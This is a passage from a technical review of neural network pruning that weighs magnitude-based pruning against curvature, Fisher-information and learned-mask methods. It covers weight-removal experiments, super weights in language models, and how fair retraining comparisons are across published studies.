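In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by multiplying the weights along each path from input to output. The path through B's first input has a product of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 before the rescaling and 3 × 0.07 = 0.21 after it. They prove that pruning changes the network's output by no more than the total fall in the absolute values of these products, multiplied by the largest input or by 1, whichever is greater. This worst-case limit does not take the loss into account, so a path with a large product may still be unimportant for the task.

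In practice, standard initialisation starts the layers at sensible relative scales, gradient descent largely preserves them, and people do not randomly rescale units after training. With very small steps and no weight decay, the sum of squares of a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of squares of its outgoing weights, stays constant during training. Weight decay shrinks this difference. With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, about 37% of the initial difference remains after 50,000 steps.

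This partly answers the objection, but the balance is between totals, not individual weights. A first-layer unit in LeNet-300-100 has 784 incoming connections and 100 outgoing ones, so even if the two totals match, its typical incoming weight is 2.8 times smaller than its typical outgoing weight. The argument also doesn't show that the curvatures are equal.

Batch normalisation, common in image networks, has mixed effects on how well weight size indicates importance. It rescales each unit's total input to have a standard spread over a batch of examples. This keeps the inputs to the next layer at similar sizes, which removes one cause of unequal curvature. But multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by 10 then has practically no effect on the output, even if the outgoing weights stay the same, so the overall size of the incoming weights is a poor indicator of the unit's importance.

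Initialisation can matter a great deal for other pruning scores too. *Robust Pruning at Initialization* (Hayou, Ton and colleagues, 2020) studied a rule that scores each untrained weight by its size multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The paper proved that badly scaled starting weights can make this rule remove every weight in a layer of a deep network at low sparsity. In simulations of a network with 100 layers of 100 units, this happened at about 22% sparsity on average.

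### When smaller weights matter more

Li, Sattar and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Weight Importance and Hessian Bias in Model Pruning*, compared magnitude with the actual effect on the loss. For any set of weights, they define three quantities:

- Natural importance: the rise in the loss when the weights in the set go to a reference value, usually zero.
- Magnitude importance: the sum of w_i² over the set.
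- Hessian importance: the sum of h_ii w_i² over the set, which is twice the total saliency from Optimal Brain Damage.

The first result concerns a linear model, which predicts an output from a weighted sum of input features, fitted to unlimited data. Converting a distance feature from kilometres to metres makes its values 1,000 times larger and its best weight 1,000 times smaller, so its magnitude importance falls by a factor of a million. Natural and Hessian importance stay the same, as they should, because the feature is as useful as before.

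When a model has more weights than training examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the scale of the features affects which one training finds. Li and colleagues tested this with 1,000 weights and 600 examples, rescaling the tenth of the features that mattered most. When they multiplied these features by 5, Hessian pruning improved at every sparsity, while magnitude pruning failed badly when it kept few weights, because the important weights had become small. When they halved these features, both methods got worse, and Hessian pruning did worse than magnitude pruning. Curvature measured on the training data can also be misleading, because the trained model relied more on the less important features and the curvature then overstated their importance as well.

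Li and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on handwritten digits. Before training, they multiplied the input-layer weights by a number c and divided the output-layer weights by c. With c = 3, the output weights start at a third of their usual size, but the loss is nine times as curved with respect to them. The input weights start at three times their usual size, with a ninth of the curvature.

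Every value of c gives the same starting function, but training then differs. Gradient descent reduces the loss mainly through the weights with higher curvature. Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much each group of weights can contribute, and for large c the input layer's share is at most on the order of 1/c⁸. The output layer therefore does more of the learning as c grows and its weights shrink. They measure a layer's contribution by returning it to its starting values, because setting the whole layer to zero would block all signal through the network.

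Magnitude pruning then removes the wrong layer. As c grew, it eventually deleted the whole output layer, and as c shrank, it deleted the whole input layer. Hessian pruning kept a stable share of both layers. After the remaining weights were retrained from their initial values, magnitude pruning was competitive only near c = 1, the standard initialisation.

People normally use c = 1, which suits magnitude pruning. The experiment supports the defence that standard training keeps the scales under control, and it shows how much magnitude pruning depends on this. However, the reversal is between layers, so it is not evidence that small weights matter more than large ones within a layer. Pruning each layer separately avoids deleting an entire layer.

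### Arguments in favour of keeping large weights

If weights start near zero, the large ones must have moved a long way during training. Lubana and Dick (2020), in *A Gradient Flow Framework for Analyzing Network Pruning*, use this to connect size with learning. They consider gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After training for a time T,

(1/T) Σ (w_i(T) − w_i(0))² ≤ L(0) − L(T)

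The left side measures how far the weights have moved, and the right side measures how much the loss has fallen. The same inequality holds for each weight separately if we define its share of the fall in loss as its squared slope added up over time. A weight that has moved by 0.8 in a time of 10 has contributed at least 0.8²/10 = 0.064 to the fall. Lubana and Dick found that ranking filters by size or by distance moved gave almost the same result, with an average correlation of 0.994.

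They conclude that a pruned network's loss will fall faster if it keeps the large weights. The inequality alone does not prove this, because it describes the weights' past contributions in the full network. It also gives only a minimum for each weight's contribution, so a weight that rose to 0.8 and returned to zero may have contributed a lot even though its minimum is zero. The argument therefore supports keeping large weights more than it supports removing small ones, and magnitude pruning depends on the small ones being expendable.

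Their experiments support the conclusion, mostly for whole filters removed early in training. They compared magnitude with a score that multiplies each weight by its slope, using three image networks, two datasets and three pruning schedules. Magnitude gave higher accuracy in 17 of the 18 comparisons, by between 0.04 and 1.43 percentage points. Multiplying the two scores together worked better still, with higher accuracy than magnitude alone in 14 of the 18.

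*Lottery Tickets in Linear Models* (Elesedy, Kanade and Teh, 2020) analyses the lottery-ticket procedure, but only for linear models and with one weight removed per round. If the features are uncorrelated and all have the same scale, each trained weight is proportional to how well its feature lines up with the outputs in the training data. The smallest weight belongs to the feature that explains the data least, so it is the right one to remove. This remains approximately true if the correlations are weak.

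They also prove that the procedure can find the right features in noisy data. Suppose only a few features have any real effect. With noise variance σ², p features and smallest nonzero eigenvalue λ_min of the feature covariance, the procedure keeps every feature whose true weight is at least γ, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples n satisfies

n ≥ 8σ² log(2p/δ) / (γ² λ_min)

If 100 uncorrelated features each have unit variance and the noise variance is 1, 266 examples are enough for a 95% probability of keeping every feature with a true weight of 0.5 or more. This assumes the procedure stops before it has to remove any feature with a real effect.

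This is the clearest theoretical case for magnitude pruning, but its conditions are strict. The theorem requires the data to determine every direction that overlaps with the true weights or with any of a broad set of similar ones. That set includes every direction, so the features must be linearly independent, which is impossible with more features than examples. Many neural networks have more weights than examples, the setting in which Li and colleagues found that feature scaling changes the solution. The theorem also assumes that every weight starts at zero, and a linear model with independent features reaches the same solution from any starting weights, so the theorem cannot explain why a winning ticket needs its original ones.

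### Magnitude as a distance in the wrong metric

In *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (September 2026), Berman, Fu, Hirst and Obirai offer a geometric account of why magnitude works as well as it does. They treat a network as a set of probabilities for the possible answers. Deleting a weight moves the network to another set of probabilities, and they want to delete the weight that moves it least. Magnitude measures how far the weight itself moves when it is set to zero, which they call "the correct geometric measure evaluated in the wrong metric".

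Their preferred metric is the Fisher information, I_kk, which measures how sensitive the network's probabilities are to weight k. They add up the distance as the weight moves to zero with the others held still. If the Fisher information stays constant along the way, the distance is

d_k = √I_kk |w_k|

Squaring this gives I_kk w_k², which ranks the weights exactly as Optimal Brain Damage does when the Fisher information replaces the curvature. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, had already derived half this quantity as a score for individual weights, estimating the Fisher information from the observed answers. Berman and colleagues add the geometric derivation and a way to improve on the constant-metric assumption.

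They tested the idea on a small fully connected network and a small vision transformer, with 55,000 to 546,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). They removed weights in steps of 10% without retraining. Each score below is the accuracy averaged from 0 to 100% sparsity, as a share of the unpruned network's accuracy.

| Network and data | Magnitude | Fisher information alone | Distance, calculated once | Distance, recalculated at each step |
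|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.891 | 0.924 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.633 | 0.634 | 0.890 | 0.893 |
| Transformer, MNIST | 0.764 | 0.565 | 0.783 | 0.865 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.678 | 0.484 | 0.751 | 0.791 |

The recalculated distance beat magnitude in all four cases. The largest gain was for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, where magnitude pruning lost half the accuracy by 60% sparsity and the distance methods lost only 3%. On MNIST, the same type of network had so much spare capacity that the choice of rule barely mattered, and the distance did slightly worse than magnitude when it was calculated only once.

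The Fisher information alone did badly, which shows that sensitivity without weight size is a poor guide to importance. Berman and colleagues take this result as evidence that the standard second-order criterion is harmful, but it doesn't count against Optimal Brain Damage or the single-weight score from Theis and colleagues, because both include the weight's size. Berman and colleagues also don't compare their distance with Optimal Brain Surgeon or with activation-weighted scores.

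Calculating the Fisher information at several points on the way to zero is the theory's largest departure from the older formula, but it made the least difference. It took between 8 and 10,720 times as long as the simpler recalculated score, with no detectable improvement in three of the four cases and a gain of 0.004 in the other. Most of the benefit came from weighting size by sensitivity and updating the sensitivity as pruning went on.

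Some of the gain over magnitude may also come from how many weights each layer kept, since all the methods used a single threshold for the whole network. A comparison in which every method kept the same number of weights in each layer would show how much better the distance is for choosing individual connections. Because the networks were not retrained, the results measure only the immediate harm from removing weights. The method also ignores interactions between weights, which Hassibi and Stork found to be large.

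### From small models to large trained networks

In theory, magnitude pruning can fail when curvatures are very uneven, inputs overlap, or layers have badly matched scales. We cannot tell from theory how common these problems are in a particular large network, because that depends on the data and on how the network trained. The strongest guarantees are for linear models, and the most detailed results about initialisation are for networks with one hidden layer.

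The approximations also get worse at the sparsities people care about, because a Taylor expansion is most reliable for small changes and removing 90% of the weights is a large one. In Le Cun and colleagues' network, the prediction was already drifting after 30% of the weights were removed. For large language models, the assumption of a local minimum may not hold even before pruning, since training often stops while the loss is still falling.

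A better estimate of the damage from removing a connection may not lead to a much better network. According to *Selection Plateau and a Sparsity-Dependent Hierarchy of Pruning Features* (2026), magnitude, second-order scores and newer rules for language models tend to perform within one or two percentage points of each other on standard benchmarks, despite their very different formulas.

Many different masks, or choices of which weights to keep, may work about equally well. In *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning*, Hayou, He and Dziugaite (2021) show that in linear regression with uncorrelated features, learning the mask gives a rule that agrees with magnitude. They then learned masks for ResNet-20, starting from the magnitude mask. The learned and original masks shared about 93% of their weights at 60% sparsity, but only about 3% at 95% sparsity.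 Yet learning the mask improved accuracy by only about one percentage point on average across several starting rules. If two almost entirely different sets of connections can work nearly as well as each other, no formula can identify a single important set. Researchers would then have to remove weights of different sizes and measure the effect, as Chen and colleagues do, to find out what large weights contribute.

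## Experiments that remove or disturb weights of different sizes

The most direct way to find out whether large weights matter more is to damage weights of different sizes and compare the results. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues did this with the small image network LeNet-5 and the much larger ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They trained each on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 photographs in 100 classes. They then ranked all of a network's weights together by magnitude, excluding biases, and split the ranking into tenths.

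### Removing one weight at a time

Their first test sets a single weight to zero, measures the network's accuracy on test images, restores the weight and moves on to the next. The weights can then be ranked by how much removing each one harms accuracy. If size and harm were unrelated, about 10% of the largest tenth of weights would also be in the most harmful tenth. The overlap was slightly over 25% on CIFAR-10 and 42% for a LeNet that Chen and colleagues trained on price charts of futures contracts. Large weights are therefore more likely than others to be among the most harmful to remove, but most of the weights in the most harmful tenth are outside the largest tenth.

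A low overlap is fairly weak evidence against magnitude, because the real agreement could be closer than the measured one. The test set has 6,000 images, so the smallest detectable change in accuracy is one image, or 0.017 percentage points. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and removing one usually changes few predictions or none. Huge numbers of weights must therefore tie or differ only by chance, and their random order pushes the overlap towards 10%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that single-weight effects are close to noise in the ResNets and consider the test most reliable on LeNet.

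There is also a problem with the formula they give for the overlap. For the m-th tenth, it counts the weights that both rankings place in their top m tenths, subtracts the same count for the top m − 1 tenths, and divides by the number of weights in a tenth. If the rankings are unrelated, the expected result is

(m² − (m − 1)²)/10 = (2m − 1)/10

If the rankings by size and by harm were unrelated, the formula would give 10% for the top tenth, 30% for the second, 50% for the third and 190% for the last. Even if the rankings are related, the ten values must average 100%, because the formula eventually counts every weight. The reported overlaps are far lower, so they cannot have come from this formula. They would fit a simpler measure, the share of each tenth by size that is also in the same tenth by harm, which would always be 10% by chance. The two measures are identical for the top tenth, so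 the problem does not affect the 25% figure.

### Weights that duplicate or offset each other

Removing weights one at a time can mislead even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose ten connections into a unit all have an input of 1 and a weight of 0.1, so that together they contribute 1 to its total. Another two connections also have an input of 1, but their weights are 3 and −2.9, so they nearly cancel. If the loss is the squared change in the total, the results are:

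| Weights removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| One of the ten weights of 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All ten weights of 0.1 | 1 |
| The weight of 3 | 9 |
| The weight of −2.9 | 8.41 |
| Both the 3 and the −2.9 | 0.01 |

Ranking weights by the damage from removing each one alone would keep the two large weights and remove the ten small ones. That is the wrong choice here, because removing all ten small weights does ten times as much damage as the sum of their individual scores, while removing both large weights does almost none. The joint damage differs from the sum of the individual scores because of the cross terms between weights, which Optimal Brain Damage leaves out.

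Ideally, one would test sets of weights, but there are far too many sets. Even a network with 40 weights has about 138 billion ways to lose half of them. *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes finding the least harmful set as a combinatorial problem that is impractical to search. In their other two tests, Chen and colleagues change a tenth of the weights at once, which includes the interactions within that tenth but can't show which of its weights were responsible for the effect.

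### Disturbing a tenth of the weights

In the second test, Chen and colleagues change the weights in one tenth without removing them, either by adding or subtracting a constant or by multiplying or dividing by a factor. For each network, dataset and operation, they find the smallest disturbance to the largest tenth that measurably hurts performance, then apply the same disturbance to each of the other nine. As a control, they apply it to a random tenth of the network's weights and average ten such runs.

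Multiplying and dividing weights give the largest effects. Dividing the largest tenth of ResNet-18's weights on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 79 points, compared with 4 for the next-largest tenth and 3 for random weights. But this comparison is biased towards large weights because scaling changes them more. Multiplying by 1.05 moves a weight of 1 by 0.05 and a weight of 0.01 by only 0.0005. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that reversing the signs of up to 100,000 random weights often does little, while reversing the signs of the largest weights disrupts most of the networks tested. As a test of sensitivity, this has the same limitation, because reversing a sign moves a weight by twice its magnitude.

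Adding a constant moves every weight by the same amount. These are the losses in accuracy:

| Weights disturbed | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Mini-ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest tenth | 45.2 | 32.9 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Second tenth | 14.7 | 17.6 | 18.9 | 11.7 |
| Fifth tenth | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Smallest tenth | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 8.9 |
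| Random tenth | 6.3 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 4.3 |

The largest tenth of the weights is by far the most sensitive in all four cases. If the loss were equally curved for every weight and the weights did not interact, an equal disturbance would do about the same damage in every tenth. Instead, larger weights seem to be more sensitive, so ranking by size also partly captures sensitivity. This supports magnitude pruning more strongly than the theory alone does.

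Some of this sensitivity may come from the layers that contain the large weights rather than from the individual weights. A filter in an early stage of ResNet-18 has 576 incoming weights, and one in the last stage has up to 4,608. Standard initialisation gives weights a smaller spread when a unit has more of them, so the early weights start out about 2.8 times as large. If all the network's weights are ranked together, the top tenth probably includes a disproportionate share of the early layers' weights. Adding a constant to most of a filter's weights also pushes its total in one direction, because the inputs from ReLU units are never negative. The random control doesn't rule out an effect of layer, because it spreads its changes evenly over the network. A control that changed the same number of weights in each layer as the experiment did would rule it out.

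Chen and colleagues give no variance estimates, and most of the differences among the lower tenths are small enough to be noise. When they subtracted a constant from ResNet-18's weights on Mini-ImageNet, changing the seventh, eighth or ninth tenth lowered accuracy by exactly 21.37 points, more than the 15.69 points for the largest tenth. Three identical results seem more likely to come from the network breaking down in the same way each time, or from an error in the table, than from a pattern in the weights. They describe the losses as percentage points, yet dividing the weights in the top tenth supposedly lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on Mini-ImageNet by 72 points, and the scale of their own accuracy plots for that dataset stops at about 40%. Some of the figures may instead be percentages of the original accuracy, which would change the size of the losses but not which tenth caused the largest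 one.

### Removing a tenth and retraining

The third test sets one tenth of the weights to zero, holds them there, and retrains the rest for 20 epochs. The networks recovered from losing any tenth except the one with the largest weights, and some ended up more accurate than before. The futures network showed the same pattern with smaller differences. It reached 50.0% accuracy without the tenth containing its largest weights and between 54.6% and 55.0% when it lost a different tenth.

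It is unclear how severe the lasting damage was. Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy was 10–20% below the original. In the body, they report that both ResNets fell to about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level for ten classes, while LeNet stayed above chance. They also write that accuracy remained at the level of the random-removal control. If so, removing the largest tenth of the weights was no worse than removing a random tenth, which is hard to reconcile with the recovery from every other cut.

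They then divided the largest tenth of the weights into narrower bands. In both ResNets, losing a band near the top 0.1% of weights caused lasting damage, but the networks recovered almost fully from losing any of the other bands.

Chen and colleagues suggest that lost capacity could explain the failure to recover. The number of weights removed can't be the only reason, since each tenth of the weights contains the same number. But a global cut could remove nearly all of one small layer, leaving a bottleneck that the other layers cannot compensate for. The network was also retrained for only twenty epochs, so "irrecoverable" here means it had not recovered by then.

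Batch normalisation is another possible explanation. It standardises a unit's total input, then multiplies the result by a learned scale, which normally starts at 1. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024) notes that these scales usually stay near 1 and reports that they were the parameters most sensitive to flipping stored bits in its tests. Most ordinary weights in a ResNet are much smaller than 1, so the scales would be near the top of any ranking by magnitude that included them. ResNet-18 has 4,800 scales, about 0.04% of its weights, and ResNet-50 has 26,560, about 0.11%.

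Setting a batch-normalisation scale to zero removes a whole filter's response to the image, not just one connection. If every scale in the first layer were zero, no information about the image could reach the rest of the network, and retraining would never raise accuracy above chance. This would explain the narrow band, the collapse to 10%, and why LeNet, which normally has no batch normalisation, did better. It is only a possibility, because Chen and colleagues exclude biases from the ranking but do not specify whether they include these scales. Repeating the experiment without the scales would test this explanation. Until then, the result is weak evidence that a few ordinary connections are irreplaceable because of their size.

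### Super weights in language models

In some language models, removing a single connection can destroy the model's ability to write. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call such a connection a super weight in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. They removed one from Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, and compared the result with removing 7,000 of its other largest weights. They measured the effect using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

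| Llama-7B | Perplexity | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Without the super weight | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 6.08 | 69.2% |

Some of those 7,000 weights are larger than the super weight, but the super weight multiplies an unusually large input, producing a very large signal that persists through the later layers. Restoring that signal after removing the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must have other effects. Yu and colleagues find super weights by running one prompt through the model and looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of a particular type of layer. Most of the models they examined have no more than three super weights, and none has more than six.

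Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models using super weights from the earlier paper. Perplexity rose enormously in all five. In OLMo-1B, it rose from 13 to about 48,000, and accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose 4,400-fold, but its accuracy on the same questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Apparently, a model can lose the ability to predict ordinary text and still often rank the right answer first among four, so the harm from removing a weight depends on the measure used.

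Subramanian and colleagues also tried to find super weights by size alone. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights of the relevant layer type, with no measurable effect. The largest weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, have a magnitude of about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. They take this as evidence that the collapse is not universal. But they did not look for activation spikes in these five models, so the models may well have super weights that are not their largest weights. The experiment does show that a weight can be among the largest in a model without being critical.

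A critical weight is not necessarily a good one to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 weights they had selected as super weights and froze the rest of OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science questions fell to about 25%. Training 4,096 random weights in the same type of layer raised it from 60.7% to 64.2%, although they ran that control only once. This differs from training a lottery ticket because the frozen weights stayed in the network and contributed to its output.

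Neither team retrained the models after removing the super weights, so these experiments measure only immediate harm. The 7,000 weights removed in the Llama comparison are only about one in a million of the model's weights, so being able to remove them safely doesn't mean the same is true of the largest 10%.

### Are small weights dispensable?

In these experiments, networks could mostly do without their small weights, at least when a moderate number were removed and the network was retrained afterwards. The evidence from Chen and colleagues is limited because they removed only a tenth of the weights at a time. After retraining, their networks usually recovered just as well from losing a tenth made up of larger weights, so the test does not show that the smallest weights are the best ones to remove.

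Saleem and colleagues made a closer comparison, removing either the smallest weights or slightly larger ones from ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, both from the full network and after three rounds of pruning. They measured how sharply the loss curved in its 100 steepest directions. The curvature was generally much higher after they removed the slightly larger weights, which they interpret as a worse starting point for retraining. They give no accuracy figures for this comparison, and the higher curvature may not lead to lower accuracy, because elsewhere in the paper they find networks with sharply curved losses that are accurate on new images.

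Saleem and colleagues also infer that the loss is not flattest in the directions of the smallest weights. If so, removing small weights raises the loss only slightly because they are already close to zero, not because the network is insensitive to changes in them. This fits the saliency formula from Optimal Brain Damage.

Chen and colleagues found that adding 0.04 to the smallest tenth of ResNet-18's weights sharply reduced its accuracy on Mini-ImageNet. They take this as a sign that small weights can matter. But the weights in that tenth are probably far smaller than 0.04, so adding 0.04 changes them much more than deleting them would. The network could be very sensitive to that change and still lose no accuracy when the weights are removed. The more serious risk in removing small weights is that many of them do the same job, like the ten weights of 0.1 above.

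### Are large weights indispensable?

Large weights are more likely to matter, but most are not essential. Some networks do better when training removes their large weights. In *Enhancing the Regularization Effect of Weight Pruning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bartoldson, Barbu and Erlebacher (2018) pruned one fully connected layer of a small image network from 1.18 million weights to about 118,000. After each epoch from the third onwards, they set the layer's largest weights to zero but kept training them, and reconsidered a random few for keeping. The removals became permanent near the end of the 20-epoch run.

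On CIFAR-10, this network reached 78% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for the unpruned network and 76.5% for one trained with dropout. Targeting the smallest weights instead brought no significant improvement. The unpruned network had begun to overfit after about five epochs, so removing large weights probably helped by stopping the network from relying too heavily on particular connections. Because the removal happened during training, the network had time to develop alternatives, so the result doesn't imply that one could delete the largest 90% of a finished network's weights.

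Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, measured how removing whole filters, rather than individual weights, affected accuracy immediately and at the end of training. They repeatedly removed the largest, smallest or random filters from the last four convolutional layers of VGG11 while it trained on CIFAR-10. Removing the largest caused the biggest drops in accuracy, but the network recovered within a few epochs and finished with higher accuracy than when they removed the smallest. Across their pruning settings, final accuracy tended to be higher when less accuracy survived each cut (correlation −0.73). Setting filters to zero for 50 training steps and then letting them learn again helped about as much as permanent removal, so the gain came from the disruption rather than from having fewer weights.

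In ResNet-18, where Bartoldson and colleagues ranked filters by the size of their outputs, removing the largest filters was no longer better than removing the smallest when the total cut rose from 46% to 59% of the network's parameters. They pruned mostly late layers, which tolerate pruning well, and did so while the network was still learning. Chen and colleagues ran a much harsher test, removing the largest tenth of weights from the whole network at once after training had finished. A network can often replace large weights if it loses them gradually and from layers with spare capacity, but there is little reason to expect the same after a sudden cut across every layer.

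## Comparisons of pruning rules when the network is retrained

The fairest way to compare two pruning rules is to prune the same network with each and retrain both versions the same way. Researchers have run many comparisons with retraining, but often something besides the rule also differed.

### The results from 2015

Han and colleagues' best-known results are for two networks that classify ImageNet photographs. A network's error is the share of photographs for which its top-ranked label is wrong.

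| Network | Weights before | Weights after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61 million | 6.7 million | 42.78% | 42.77% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 10.3 million | 31.50% | 31.34% |

Most of the pruned weights were in a few very large layers. AlexNet's three fully connected layers have 59 million of its weights, and Han and colleagues kept about 10% of those. They kept about 37% of the weights in the convolutional layers, including 84% in the first, which is sensitive to pruning. In VGG-16, they kept only about 4% of the 120 million weights in two fully connected layers. These layers were far bigger than they needed to be, so pruning may not remove as large a share of the weights in networks without them.

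Without retraining, pruning could remove only about half of AlexNet's connections before accuracy fell. With retraining, it could remove roughly another 39% of the original weights without losing accuracy. Retraining also spread out the remaining weights. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, almost all the weights were between −0.015 and 0.015 before pruning, and the remaining weights ranged from −0.025 to 0.025 after retraining.

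A recent method also ends up removing about half the weights. Wang, Guralnik and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Model Pruning*, calculate how many weights to keep from their magnitudes alone:

N_eff = (Σ|w_i|)² / Σw_i²

If all the weights have the same magnitude, N_eff equals the total number of weights and the procedure removes none. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, N_eff is about 64% of the total. The procedure does not include retraining. It removed between 43% and 62% of the weights in four networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the loss fell slightly each time.

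Because L1 regularisation was better before retraining and L2 was better afterwards, Han and colleagues tried pruning with L1 and retraining with L2, but this was no better than using L2 throughout.

Two pruning rules can perform equally well without retraining but very differently with it. *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers* (2026) compares scoring groups of weights by their squares (L2) with scoring them by their absolute values (L1). Without retraining, both rules reached 20.7% sparsity before performance fell below the required level. With retraining, L2 reached 72.2% and L1 reached 43.5%.

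Han and colleagues compared their results with published figures for other ways of compressing AlexNet, such as making its layers smaller, which gave an error of 47.18% with 13.8 million weights. They did not report a random-pruning control or retrain a network after using another rule to choose which individual weights to prune. Their experiments therefore show that keeping the largest weights is enough after retraining, but not that it is better than keeping another set of the same size.

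### Magnitude against rules that learn what to remove

Gale and colleagues made that comparison in 2019, with over 4,000 experiments on two large networks. One was ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, and the other was a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained to translate English into German. They compared gradual magnitude pruning with random pruning and two more elaborate methods:

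- Variational dropout adds random noise to each weight during training and learns how much noise to add. After training, it removes the weights with the most noise relative to their size.
- L0 regularisation adds a penalty for the number of nonzero weights. Each weight has a gate that is randomly open or closed during training, and the network learns how likely each gate is to be open.

Gale and colleagues trained every method for the same number of steps, 500,000 for the Transformer and 128,000 for ResNet-50. They also tuned each method extensively, with no set limit, which makes this one of the fairest comparisons available.

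On the Transformer, variational dropout and L0 regularisation were best at low to middling sparsity. Magnitude pruning beat variational dropout from 80% sparsity upwards and was the best method at high sparsity. All three beat random pruning, although random pruning did surprisingly well. On ResNet-50, variational dropout matched or beat magnitude pruning. Its advantage was clearest at high sparsity, where it kept accuracy above 70% with less than 4% of the weights. In hundreds of attempts on this network, L0 regularisation either removed no weights or reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing.

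The methods also differed in how many weights they kept in each layer. Magnitude pruning removed the same share from every layer, while the other two methods learned a separate share for each. On ResNet-50, variational dropout kept more of the first and last layers, which are unusually important for accuracy. Gale and colleagues therefore spared those two layers in magnitude pruning and trained the network for 1.5 times as long. Magnitude pruning then reached 76.52% accuracy at 80% sparsity, against 76.69% for the full network, and beat variational dropout at all but the highest sparsities.

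The allocation and the training time changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The full network and variational dropout also didn't get the extra training. However, when both pruning methods trained for the same number of steps, variational dropout had the advantage of more computation. It used 32 processors for 9.75 hours, or 312 processor-hours, compared with 100 for magnitude pruning. Even with 1.5 times the training, magnitude pruning would have used about half as much.

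Gale and colleagues suspect that variational dropout's remaining advantage at the highest sparsities comes from how it distributes connections across layers. If so, the experiment shows little difference between the two rules in how well they choose connections within a layer.

### The same weights removed, different retraining

The retraining method can change the result even when the pruning rule stays the same. Renda and colleagues always pruned by magnitude and compared fine-tuning, weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding on three image networks and a translation network. In their one-shot tests, all three methods start from the same trained network with the same weights removed, so any difference in accuracy comes from the retraining.

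Fine-tuning, weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding differed little in accuracy at low sparsity. At higher sparsity, fine-tuning lost the most accuracy, and learning-rate rewinding did slightly better than weight rewinding. Both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning for the same number of retraining epochs when retraining lasted between 25% and 90% of the original training time. Since learning-rate rewinding keeps the trained weights, as fine-tuning does, much of fine-tuning's disadvantage must come from its low learning rate.

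Using repeated pruning with learning-rate rewinding, Renda and colleagues removed 83% of ResNet-50's weights while matching its original accuracy. The best earlier result was 80.5%, from a method that used reinforcement learning to decide how much of each layer to prune. Renda and colleagues retrained for 720 epochs (eight rounds of 90), compared with 376 for the earlier method. However, the 376 epochs don't include the reinforcement learning, whereas Renda and colleagues used the same pruning settings for every network.

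Learning-rate rewinding often made lightly pruned networks more accurate than the original. Some of this gain may come from training for longer at a higher learning rate. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) controls for this in an image transformer by giving the full network the same extra training. Without this control, the extra training can hide a loss of accuracy caused by pruning.

What counts as an equal training budget is also unclear. Gale and colleagues match training steps, and Renda and colleagues match retraining epochs. For some of the methods it compares against, *Gradual Capacity Growth for Sparse Network Discovery* (2025) instead matches epochs multiplied by the number of trainable weights. By that measure, 100 epochs with the full network count the same as 1,000 epochs with a tenth of its weights. A method that is sparse from the start can therefore train for many more epochs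 on the same budget, although ordinary hardware may not achieve the saving in computation.

Poor retraining settings seem to be common. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) reports that several pruning papers used settings far from the best, which distorted their comparisons. The paper attributes the benefit of a higher learning rate during retraining to trainability, which is how easily a network can still learn after pruning. A pruning rule that kept the right connections may therefore still lose a comparison because its network needed different retraining.

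### How inconsistent the comparisons are

Of the 81 papers that Blalock and colleagues reviewed, more than a quarter did not compare their method with any earlier one, and another quarter compared it with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of network and dataset, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, published results for magnitude pruning varied with the implementation, pruning schedule and fine-tuning almost as much as results varied between different rules. A gap of one percentage point between results from two papers is therefore very weak evidence that one rule is better than the other.

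They then pruned more than 800 networks themselves with shared software. Besides magnitude and random pruning, they tested a gradient score, which multiplies each weight by the slope of the loss. They tried the magnitude and gradient rules with one threshold for the whole network and with a separate threshold for each layer. Magnitude usually beat the gradient score, a single threshold usually beat separate ones, and random pruning was worst.

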